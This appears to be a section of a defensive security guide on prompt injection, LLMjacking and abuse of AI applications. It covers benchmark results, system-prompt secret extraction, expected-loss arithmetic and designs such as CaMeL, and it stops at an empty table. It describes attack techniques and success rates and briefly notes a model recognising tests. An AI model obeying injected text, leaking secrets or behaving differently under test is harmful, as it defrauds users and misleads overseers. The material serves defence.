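A stranger can put text into someone's account history by sending them a bank transfer. If an assistant reads that history to answer a question about recent payments, the stranger's text enters its context. Unlike the thefts described earlier, this indirect prompt injection can cause harm through the assistant's answer alone, without the assistant sending data or making a payment. Judged only by its tools, an assistant that can do nothing but read transactions would pass both the lethal trifecta and Rule of Two checks, yet it could still tell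 a customer to call a criminal's phone number.

Customers are probably easier to deceive this way than by email. They have logged in to the bank's own app, asked a question themselves and received an answer that may mention their real transactions. The message also doesn't pass through spam filters, and advice to "check with your bank" is little help if they think the bank has just answered.

One million transfers of €0.02 would cost €20,000. The attacker would also have to find a million suitable account numbers and get past any bank limits on the number of transfers. A bank might well notice one account sending two cents to thousands of strangers. The attacker would therefore probably need many accounts, and opening those costs money or requires stolen identities.

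The €20,000 pays for a million attempts, only some of which would produce a victim. Suppose that 5% of the recipients ask the assistant about recent payments while the transfer is still in view, and that the model follows the text half the time. Then 25,000 people see the message. If 2% of them do what it says, there are 500 victims, and the transfers cost €40 for each. These percentages are assumptions and don't come from Blue41's test, but they illustrate how a scam could pay for itself even when most attempts fail, provided that the average victim loses more than €40 and the attacker's other costs are low.

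An assistant that can also send messages may pass the attack on to more people, as Radware showed with ZombieAgent. The attacker would then not have to pay for every recipient. An assistant that can only reply to the customer using it can't spread the attack, but all of a company's customers could still see the same message if the attacker's text is in a shared source, such as a product review or help page.

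### How quotas set the volume

A quota is a limit on how much an account can generate in a given period. Providers usually set it high enough for a customer's busiest minute, but a thief can use the full amount all day. A limit of 60 images a minute allows 3,600 an hour, or 86,400 a day. A shop that makes 500 product pictures a day might have that quota without noticing, and someone who stole its key could generate more than 170 times as many images as the shop does.

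Other limits may stop the thief sooner. The table assumes that each image costs $0.04 and that the thief has one key with a quota of 60 requests a minute.

| Additional limit | Most images in a day |
|---|---|
| None | 86,400 |
| A daily budget of $500 that cuts off access | 12,500 |
| A cap of 1,000 images a day | 1,000 |
| A filter that blocks 99% of requests | 864 |

The budget helps only if it cuts off access. If it only sends a warning, the thief can continue until someone reads it, and a full day at the maximum rate would cost the victim $3,456. The filter's result also depends on the attacker not learning from rejected requests. If the attacker learns enough to reduce the share blocked from 99% to 90%, the daily total rises from 864 to 8,640.

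For text, providers often set quotas in tokens. With a quota of 100,000 output tokens a minute, a thief could produce 250 scam letters a minute at 400 tokens each, or 360,000 a day. In either case, ten stolen keys with the same quota allow ten times as much.

The total also depends on how many accounts an attacker can open. Microsoft reports that Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that sold fake Microsoft accounts, created about 750 million of them.

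These calculations give a maximum. Storm-2139's "thousands" of images took about eight weeks, but a single key at 60 images a minute could have produced 5,000 in under an hour and a half. Microsoft's filters may have held the group back, the group may have had few users, or Microsoft may have counted only the images it could identify. An estimate from quotas alone would have been far too high for Storm-2139, but it is still useful for judging how much harm could be done in a day if the filters fail.

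### The Grok images and the number of people harmed

An application that is open to the public and fulfils harmful requests can produce harmful content in bulk without being compromised, so users don't need to steal a key or plant instructions. Around the turn of 2026, users of X asked Grok to edit photographs of women and sometimes children so that they appeared in revealing clothes or sexual poses. Grok did so and posted many of the results publicly.

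The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *The New York Times* estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. This lower figure covers a shorter period and excludes images of men and children. Both figures are estimates from samples or automated classification rather than counts by xAI.

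Three million images in eleven days is about 190 a minute, roughly three times the rate in the stolen-key example. The main difference from Storm-2139 is that Grok's users didn't need to hide behind another customer's account. A review that covered only injection and stolen credentials would have missed the problem. Checking the conditions for bulk content given earlier would have caught it, since Grok could make the images, its filtering was weak and it had no effective limit on volume.

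X also distributed the images, which matters when estimating the harm. A person can generate 10,000 images and keep them in a private folder, or generate one and send it to the victim's employer. The number of images therefore says little about the number of people harmed, and an assessor should estimate three quantities separately:

- Output generated depends on quotas, filters, the number of keys or accounts, and the length of the attack.
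- Output distributed depends on whether the application can publish or send what it makes, and on what the attacker does with copies elsewhere.
- People harmed includes those who appear in the images, those who see or believe the content, and those who lose money to it. One person may appear in hundreds of images, and one scam message may reach thousands of readers.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million is a count of images produced. It doesn't establish how many showed real people who had not consented, so it can't be converted into a number of victims. Deleting a public post may leave copies on other sites. Intimate images can cause serious and lasting harm even when they circulate privately among a few people, so a low distribution count is no reason to treat a case as minor.

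### Signs of abuse and first steps

The signs of LLMjacking appear mostly in the model provider's records:

- A sudden rise in use or cost, especially at hours when the application is normally quiet.
- Requests for models or kinds of output that the application never uses, such as images from an account that only summarises documents.
- A rise in requests that the provider's filters reject, or a warning from the provider about prohibited content.
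- Model use in the provider's records that has no matching entry in the application's own logs.
- An attempt to log in with a placeholder key of the sort that developers use in tests, or one internet address that tries several kinds of AI server. Cohen and Fogel recommend alerts for both.

A hijacked assistant leaves different traces. Its replies may contain unfamiliar links or phone numbers, or ask customers for passwords. The same outside text may turn up in many customers' contexts. A bank may see a run of tiny transfers from one sender to unrelated accounts. Customer complaints may be the earliest sign, so support staff need to know that a message shown by the assistant could have come from an attacker.

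If someone is using stolen model access:

1. Revoke the key at the provider, even if the application stops working for a while. If the company runs its own model server, block access from the internet and require authentication before reconnecting it.
2. Look for other keys and user accounts that the intruder may have created or copied. Lower the quota on every remaining key until this is finished.
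3. Tell the provider that the key was stolen and ask it to preserve the records. Do this before the provider suspends the account, if possible, because the activity will look like the customer's own.
4. Save the usage logs and any prompts. If they may include sexual images of children, ask the police or a recognised reporting hotline how to handle them before anyone copies or forwards the files.
5. Find out how the key leaked. A new key in the same published code or on the same infected computer will soon be in the thief's hands too.

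If the assistant is delivering harmful messages, the company should switch it off or stop it from reading the source of the attacker's text, then remove that text before restoring normal service. It should use another channel, such as a notice elsewhere in the app, to warn customers who may have seen the messages, and give them a phone number they can check independently. If the material has already appeared in public, the company should report it to each site that hosts it, because changes to its own application won't remove those copies.

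## Testing the application and estimating the loss

An inventory of tools, credentials and quotas shows the most an attacker could take. To estimate the likely loss, an assessor also needs to know how often an attack would succeed. Assessors usually find this out by attacking a copy of the application.

### Testing for completed harm

A tester should count an attack as successful only if it would have caused the harm: money arrived in the tester's account, or a planted secret reached a server outside the application. The model's reply is poor evidence of either. It may state that a payment was sent when the payment service rejected the order, or it may be a refusal even though the model sent the money two steps earlier.

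Suppose the company behind the personal assistant wants to know whether a stranger's email can cause a payment or a leak. The tester could proceed like this:

1. Copy the application with the same model, system prompt, tools and limits, but connect it to a test mailbox and a wallet of test money.
2. Put a fake key in an old message, and set up a payee account and a web server that only the tester can read.
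3. Write down what counts as success, such as any rise in the payee's balance or any appearance of the fake key in the server's log.
4. Send the malicious email from an outside address, then make an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary of new mail.
5. Read the result from the payment service's records and the server's log.
6. Reset the conversation, the saved notes and the wallet before the next attempt.

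Without the reset, one attempt can influence the next, as it could in the TicketOracle trials.

The tester should also record how far each failed attack got. For example, the model might order a £300 payment to the attacker that only the £200 confirmation limit stops. If the tester records only "no loss", whoever later decides to raise the limit won't know that the model failed and that the limit prevented the payment.

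For bulk content, the tester can measure the real quota with harmless text and check the filter with a few prohibited requests, so there is no need to generate thousands of scam letters.

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If 6 of 200 malicious emails lead to a payment, the rate is 3%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that a defence wrongly flags. A filter that flags 10 of 200 genuine invoices has a false positive rate of 5%. A test needs both figures because a filter that blocks everything stops every attack but also blocks all legitimate requests.

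### AgentDojo and FinVault

This kind of test goes back to AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *FinVault* that it moved testing from fixed prompts to changing environments in which an agent carries out realistic tasks with tools. AgentDojo has 97 tasks, and Debenedetti and colleagues used it to test ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method is still used, but those first scores are now of little use for choosing a model.

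FinVault, released in January 2026, applies the method to finance. Yang and colleagues built 31 sandboxed scenarios from regulatory cases, such as approving a loan or reviewing an insurance claim. Each scenario has tools, a database the agent can change, permission checks, compliance rules and an audit log. An attack succeeds if it triggers one of 107 planted vulnerabilities. The software checks for this using the tool call, the change in the database and the conversation. About a third of the vulnerabilities are breaches of compliance rules, 28% are fraudulent approvals and only 12% are leaks of information.

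The researchers attacked every vulnerability with eight techniques, for a total of 856 attacks, and added 107 legitimate requests. Specialists in finance and security wrote the original attacks, a language model produced variations, and experts checked them. The table gives the results for ten models with no added defences.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Vulnerabilities that at least one attack triggered |
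|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

Which model looks safest depends on the measure. Haiku resisted slightly more attacks than Sonnet, but Sonnet had fewer vulnerabilities that at least one of the attacks could trigger. The right-hand column is the better guide if an attacker can try all eight techniques.

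Success rates also varied by attack technique. Against Qwen3-Max, 64.5% of the attacks that assigned the model a role succeeded, compared with 41.1% of those that disguised the text with an encoding. Encoded text rarely worked against Sonnet (0.9%). The most effective technique against it was building up to the request gradually (14.0%), so a test made of single messages would have understated its vulnerability. Yang and colleagues also report that insurance tasks were the easiest to attack, but this result is hard to interpret because their appendix lists the review of insurance claims under credit and the review of cross-border transfers under securities.

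FinVault's attacks are written as requests from the user, so it measures what a dishonest customer or employee could get an agent to do. Attacks through a poisoned web page might succeed more or less often. FinVault also counts every successful attack equally, whether the agent skipped an audit entry or approved a fraudulent loan.

Yang and colleagues then tested three guard models, which are classifiers that inspect requests for signs of an attack:

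| Guard model | Attacks flagged | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged a larger share of legitimate requests than of attacks, so it did worse than random guessing. Yang and colleagues call Llama Guard 4 the most practical of the three for monitoring, but that seems too favourable. If 10 of every 10,000 requests were attacks, Llama Guard 4 would flag about 6 of them along with nearly 3,000 legitimate requests, which is almost 500 false alarms for each attack it caught.

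It would also be a mistake to estimate the combined success rate by multiplying the two tables together. A guard that catches 61% of attacks cuts the success rate by 61% only if it is equally good at catching the attacks that work and the ones that would have failed anyway. The attacks that fool the model may well be the ones that look most like normal business, which are probably the hardest for a guard to catch. Running the attacks against the model and the guard together would measure the combined rate directly.

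### Nevan: secrets in the system prompt

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes a much larger test, from November 2026, that looked for a single failure. The project, called Nevan, covered the 363 text models in OpenRouter's catalogue on 6 October. The researchers gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, OpenCode running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then tried to persuade the model to reveal the code, while a human researcher guided the agent. Software checked each reply for the exact code and hid the code from the agent so that it couldn't carry it over into its next attempt.

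The code appeared in the output of 296 models, or 82%. Another 50 never output it, and the researchers discarded 17 that they couldn't test, for example because the model only produced audio. Without those 17, the share rises to 86%.

This is closer to completed harm than a rude reply is, because the attacker obtained the secret. If a developer had put a working API key in the system prompt, anyone who could chat with the application might have been able to take and use it. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues recommend keeping secrets out of system prompts and enforcing important rules in code, which is sound advice whatever the exact percentage.

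The 82% figure doesn't measure how likely an attack is to work, because the researchers stopped counting once a model had leaked. A model that leaked once in fifty conversations counts the same as one that leaked every time. The researchers didn't repeat attempts systematically or report confidence intervals. The code had no meaning, and a model might be less likely to leak something labelled as a password or a patient's record. All the attacks were direct requests from the user, with no tools, mailbox or planted web page.

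More than half of the successful attacks used a language other than English, most often French. However, the researchers tried French first and stopped testing a model once it had leaked, so the result doesn't show that French works best. It is still a reason to test in several languages.

Most of the recent flagship models kept the code secret, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5 leaked it. Newer models generally seem to do better, but GPT-5 kept the code secret while the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 leaked it, so it is worth repeating the tests after upgrading the model behind an application.

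### Results that developers publish

Developers report some tests of their own models in system cards, the safety documents released with a model. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol robustness scores of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If robustness means the share of attacks that failed, about 3 in 100 indirect attacks worked, compared with 1 in 10,000 direct ones. The indirect score matters more for an agent that reads text written by strangers.

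The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports that attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result applies to Anthropic's own software, and another company that builds a browsing agent on the same model may lack the safeguards around it.

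Older Anthropic figures show how much the number of attempts matters:

| Model or card | Test | Result | Who supplied the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | "Very strong" injection attacks | 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten, 63% at 100 | Gray Swan |
| Anthropic's card of February 2026 | An agent that operates a computer through its screen | 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th without safeguards, 57.1% by the 200th with them | Anthropic published the result |
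| Claude Opus 5 | General injection benchmark | 2.0% within 15 attempts | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 97.13% robustness | OpenAI published the result |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the February figures come from VentureBeat. An assessor who saw only the 4.7% figure would badly underestimate what a patient attacker could do to Opus 4.5.

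The rows can't be used as a ranking because each test uses different attacks and counts results differently. Other developers may publish nothing comparable. When VentureBeat compared documents from mid-2026, OpenAI had given one score for GPT-5.5, from an internal test with known attacks. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta relied on AgentDojo. Of the four developers, only Anthropic reported how attack success rose with repeated attempts.

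These figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, and Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A newer model isn't always more resistant. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted what both GPT-6.2 models refuse after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI also saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, its scores will overstate its resistance.

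### Why a fixed list of attacks understates the risk

A benchmark usually contains attacks written in advance, but a real attacker can read the refusal, change the text and try again. Developers can also train their models on known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that its latest models have "saturated" commonly used robustness tests, so these tests can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. OpenAI responded by training another model to invent new attacks.

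Nevan gives a rough idea of how much persistence matters. The techniques prepared in advance obtained the code from 234 models, so stopping there would have given a headline figure of 64%. The agent found another 59 by working alone for about five and a half hours, and the remaining three came from techniques found in the literature or from human steering. Returns then fell sharply, with the later, human-steered phase adding only one model in about 2,700 conversations.

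Published defences can also be weaker than their test results suggest. Yang and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Milad Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which reported that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, got past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *When AI Meets Wall Street* that researchers have tested many defences for financial AI only on simplified benchmarks.

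One remedy is to invite people to attack the application. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection that Gray Swan ran. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. A smaller company can pay a tester for a fixed number of days and ask for the success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts. It should keep some attacks secret from its developers, who may otherwise fix little beyond the specific attacks they have seen.

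A fixed list is still worth running. It takes little effort and catches mistakes such as the one Bankr's developers made when they lost a safeguard in a rewrite. Forcepoint also found that some real attackers still rely on stock phrases.

### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose an application resists all 20 attacks in a test. If the true success rate of attacks were 14%, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out success rates above roughly 14% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. In general, if all n attacks fail, the upper limit p on the success rate at the same confidence is found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The simpler formula 3/n gives nearly the same answer.

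| Trials without a success | Highest true rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The zero for Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios is thus compatible with a true rate as high as about 2%, if each scenario counts as one independent trial. The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test. For an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, the formula gives a true rate below 0.05%, but Willison (2026) notes that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. He thinks the way developers now train models has made injection much harder, but he still wouldn't deploy an application in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

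Repeated attempts can also make a low success rate dangerous. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One success may be enough to make a payment agent send the money, as happened with Freysa's prize pool.

But real attempts are rarely independent. If they were, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would give an attacker targeting Opus 4.5 a 99% chance of succeeding within 100 tries, but the measured figure was 63%. Similarly, in FinVault, a 6.7% success rate with eight attempts per vulnerability should have led attackers to trigger about 43% of Haiku's vulnerabilities, but they triggered 26%. Some targets are vulnerable to several attacks and others to none, so repeating similar attacks succeeds less often than the formula predicts. An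 assessor who has a measured figure for repeated attempts should use it instead of the calculated one.

### Working out an expected loss

To turn a success rate into money, an assessor needs to know how many agents will meet the attack and what each success costs. Take some invented numbers. A company has 100,000 agents that can pay, 5% of them read a planted page, and 2% of those do what it says:

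100,000 × 5% × 2% = 100 payments

If 100 unauthorised payments go through at $3 each, the price of the fake developer licence, the loss is $300. At $5,000 each, the amount in the PayPal instruction that Forcepoint found, the loss is $500,000. The success rate is the same in both cases, so a security report that gives only that rate doesn't show how much the company could lose.

The 2% has to apply to the agents in use. Four of the 26 models in Zscaler's test (15%) paid for the licence, but that doesn't mean 15% of users would lose money. If those four models ran 1% of the company's agents and complied half the time, only 0.5% of the agents that read the page would pay. Nevan's 82% has the same problem, and the catalogue also contains many niche models and old versions that few people may use.

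Limits enforced by the wallet change the result a great deal, but not for every attack. The table shows the loss from the same 100 agents.

| Limit on each agent | One $3 payment | One $5,000 payment | Repeated payments for one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | $500,000 | Everything in the wallets |
| $200 per payment | $300 | $0 | Everything in the wallets, $200 at a time |
| $200 per payment and $500 a day | $300 | $0 | Up to $50,000 |

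The zeros depend on the attacker not knowing about the limit. An attacker who knows about it can request one $200 payment from each agent and collect $20,000 in total. The daily limit holds the loss to $50,000 only if someone notices the attack within a day. If nobody notices for ten days, the total could reach $500,000 again.

The inputs are also uncertain. If the 2% came from a test in which 2 of 100 attacks succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. With no limits, the loss from $5,000 payments would then range from roughly $60,000 to $1.8 million. The 5% is probably even less certain, because it depends on how well the attacker promotes the page.

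A correct expected loss can still be misleading because it doesn't show how large the worst case is. Suppose the 5,000 agents that read the page all run the same model with the same instructions. It may then be more realistic to assume a 2% chance that the page works on all of them and a 98% chance that it works on none. The expected number of payments is still 100 and the expected loss at $5,000 each is still $500,000, but the company will lose either nothing or $25 million. A company with $1 million in reserve could survive a loss of $500,000 but not one of $25 million. The daily limit of $500 would reduce the worst case to $2.5 million a day.

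The average loss per victim can also be misleading. A hundred victims who lose $5,000 on average might include 99 people who lose $50 each and one business that loses $495,050. The company might easily be able to refund the 99 people, who lost $4,950 in total. To protect the business, it would have to find out before the attack which agents can reach unusually large accounts and set separate limits for those agents.

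## Limiting what a compromised application can do

A developer can make the model better at refusing injected instructions, or limit the harm the application can do when the model follows them. A resistant model can keep all its tools, but an attacker who finds wording that works can do whatever the application permits. Tight limits cap the loss at a known amount, but users lose some of the application's features.

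### Resistance or limits

Recent models have strengthened the case for relying on a model's own resistance to attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models against 949 attacks each, in agents with no other defence. None of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, compared with 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1. Resistance also restricts users little, and it helps when the reply itself is harmful, as when a bank's assistant repeats a criminal's message.

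However, Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's 0% attack success rate may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and they cite a large test with adaptive attacks in which every leading model sometimes failed. A low rate can also mean that a model is too weak to carry out the attack. Only 2.1% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but it completed just 28% of ordinary tasks. Training against injection has similar limits. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist them, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% on a harder benchmark.

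One reason to limit what an application can do is that some attacks will still get past its other defences. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the 1% that works. Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that developers should expect LLM applications to be compromised. Limits are also easier to verify than a model's resistance to attack, since an assessor can check a bank's payment cap but can't list every sentence that might fool a model.

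Restricting an agent makes it less useful. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper whose designs protect agents by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks. This suits an agent that only pays invoices better than it suits a general assistant, which people buy because it can attempt almost anything.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, thinks some agents should not be deployed. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf had agents from Anthropic and OpenAI check untrusted code for security flaws, and text injected into the code got the agents to run malicious commands on the user's machine. AI Now recommends against deploying any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It advises organisations to keep agentic AI out of cyber defence, national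 security and critical infrastructure. It considers human approval an insufficient safeguard because people under time pressure stop examining what they approve.

This advice seems right where one failure could be catastrophic. If applied everywhere, it would also rule out the personal assistant with a £500 wallet, whose owner might reasonably accept losing that much. AI Now mainly argues that nobody can fix the problem inside the model. That argument is weaker against a design that keeps the attacker's text away from whatever chooses the actions.

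### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a design of this kind. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where a capability is a label on a piece of data that determines how the application may use it. Willison gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

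1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program: get the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address. This model never sees the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it as a variable.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks where the address came from. If the address is unfamiliar, it can ask the user for approval.

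If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the instruction can't add that step, because the privileged model wrote the plan before anything read the email. Willison had proposed a similar division between two models in 2023, but in his version the attacker could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the assistant would then send the message there.

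CaMeL closes this gap with its labels. Each value carries a record of its sources and of who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). When the program combines two values, the result inherits the restrictions on both. The interpreter can then block a private file from being sent to anyone who isn't permitted to read it. One of *CaMeLoT*'s own rules forbids any money transfer whose recipient or amount came from an untrusted source.

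These protections apply only to actions. A malicious email can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, and CaMeL does not stop a customer from asking for a thousand scam letters. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If the rules require users to make too many decisions, they may start approving everything.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

CaMeL blocks nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, but its rules about data strongly affect how much useful work it completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026) ran it on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with those rules off and on, and compared it with their own agent, RANDORI.

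| System and model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without data rules, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without data rules, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with data rules, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with data rules, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI, GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI, MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

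Fixing the plan in advance blocks many attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never include. For example, if the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, the plan contains no payment.

Fixing the plan in advance does not protect the application if the plan is to follow instructions that an attacker can write. One task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs without data rules, the privileged model wrote a program that matched each instruction in the file to a tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the actions. The data rules prevent this, but usefulness fell by almost half because they also block legitimate tasks, such as paying the bill in a file.

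Other tests show even greater drawbacks to CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL across all of AgentDojo, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system that lets the agent choose each step as it goes, completed 59 and blocked slightly fewer attacks. CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task.

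Some of the measured safety comes from agents that don't finish the user's task. In tests with MiniMax-M2.7, *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 cases in which CaMeL resisted the attack but did not complete the task. In 4,706 of them, the agent had made at most two tool calls. An agent that stops after reading the mailbox will resist most attacks, so an assessor should count how many attacks failed while the user's task succeeded.

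CaMeL seems to reduce task success less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without data rules on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, and found that task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

A developer who copies only one part of CaMeL's design also can't expect the same protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style gate that checked an agent's shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) against a policy drawn only from the user's request. The gate didn't measurably reduce attack success for most of the models tested. This result applies only to this adaptation, which left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model.

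### Later designs and remaining gaps

RANDORI recovers much of the lost usefulness in two ways. It first tests its plan on artificial data, so it can correct programming errors before it reads anything an attacker wrote. The planning model can also approve a particular use of untrusted data in advance, such as paying the amount in a named file. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment specified in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Rules based on where data came from can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one when the user has told the agent to trust the file.

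Garby and colleagues also found a leak in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, removes the mark if the account balance is low, and then emails an outsider if the mark is still there. For a rich customer, the program never changes the mark, so CaMeL doesn't label it as secret, and the email reveals that the balance isn't low. An outsider normally can't write the program, so this is probably more a gap in CaMeL's guarantee than an easy way to steal data. Garby and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that the software RANDORI runs on prevents this kind of leak.

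CaMeL checks its rules while the plan is running, so it may detect a forbidden payment only after several earlier steps have run. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before it runs. It converts the program into a map of every order in which the steps could run and searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. It gives any such path to the privileged model, which can rewrite the plan. The check sometimes blocks a safe plan because it can't predict how often a loop will repeat.

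*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which uses a compiler for a similar purpose. The agent writes code in the programming language Scala, and the compiler checks the code before it runs and rejects it if it tries to use access it hasn't been given. According to Garby and colleagues, TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attack trials on the AgentDojo benchmark, and the exception came from how the benchmark scores quoted hotel reviews.

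Systems with several agents need an extra safeguard. Peters-Gill and colleagues built one in which a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. Each agent ran CaMeL without data rules. A hidden instruction in the database reached the notification agent as part of the coordinator's request, so that agent trusted it and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and software refuses any instruction that contains data from a tool. No attack succeeded against it in the benchmark. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced task success by 3.2 points more than ordinary CaMeL did.

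Attackers can also influence which branch of a fixed plan the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and shows that it affects agents that operate a computer through its screen. For example, if the plan is to buy from the shop with the lowest price, an attacker can use a false price to direct the purchase to their own shop without adding a step to the plan. The paper tests repeated checks of what the agent sees, but limits on the purchase itself would still be useful.

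### Credentials, outbound channels and quotas

Developers can apply simpler limits without rebuilding the application. These limits also work when an attacker bypasses the model with stolen credentials, if the service receiving the request enforces them.

Developers can apply least privilege by giving an application narrow credentials. If an assistant needs only the latest 200 of a user's 10,000 emails, limiting its access to those 200 reduces the exposed mail by 98%. Many mail services only offer access to the whole mailbox, so the developer may have to put a small program between the assistant and the mail service to enforce the limit. The drawback is that the assistant can't find older emails the user asks about, such as a booking for last year's holiday.

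Short-lived credentials mainly limit the harm from theft. An application often holds an access token that expires within hours and a refresh token that obtains new ones, so the expiry does little to stop a thief who copies both. The developer should store refresh tokens separately and issue access tokens only while a task is in progress. If 10 of the bookkeeping company's 400 customers have a task running when a thief copies the active tokens, the thief gets 10 tokens instead of 400. Jobs that run overnight without the user will still need standing access. A short lifetime does little to stop a hijacked model, because the model uses the token during the task, while it is still valid.

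Restrictions on outbound channels should limit volume as well as destination. If an assistant can open only 20 new web addresses a day, with at most 2,000 characters in each, a hijacked model can send out at most about 44 of the user's 900-character emails a day, but it could still send out a password. The developer can increase protection by blocking new addresses altogether, but then the assistant can't do open-ended research.

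Quotas need to block further calls when they are reached, not just trigger a warning. Zhang and colleagues include floods of tool calls and calls to expensive tools in their list of attacks on LLM applications. An attacker can also use up a quota to lock out legitimate users. Separate keys for separate functions reduce that damage. For example, a shop that reaches its limit on product pictures can still answer customers' questions.

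| Limit | Data extraction | Unauthorised payment | Bulk harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
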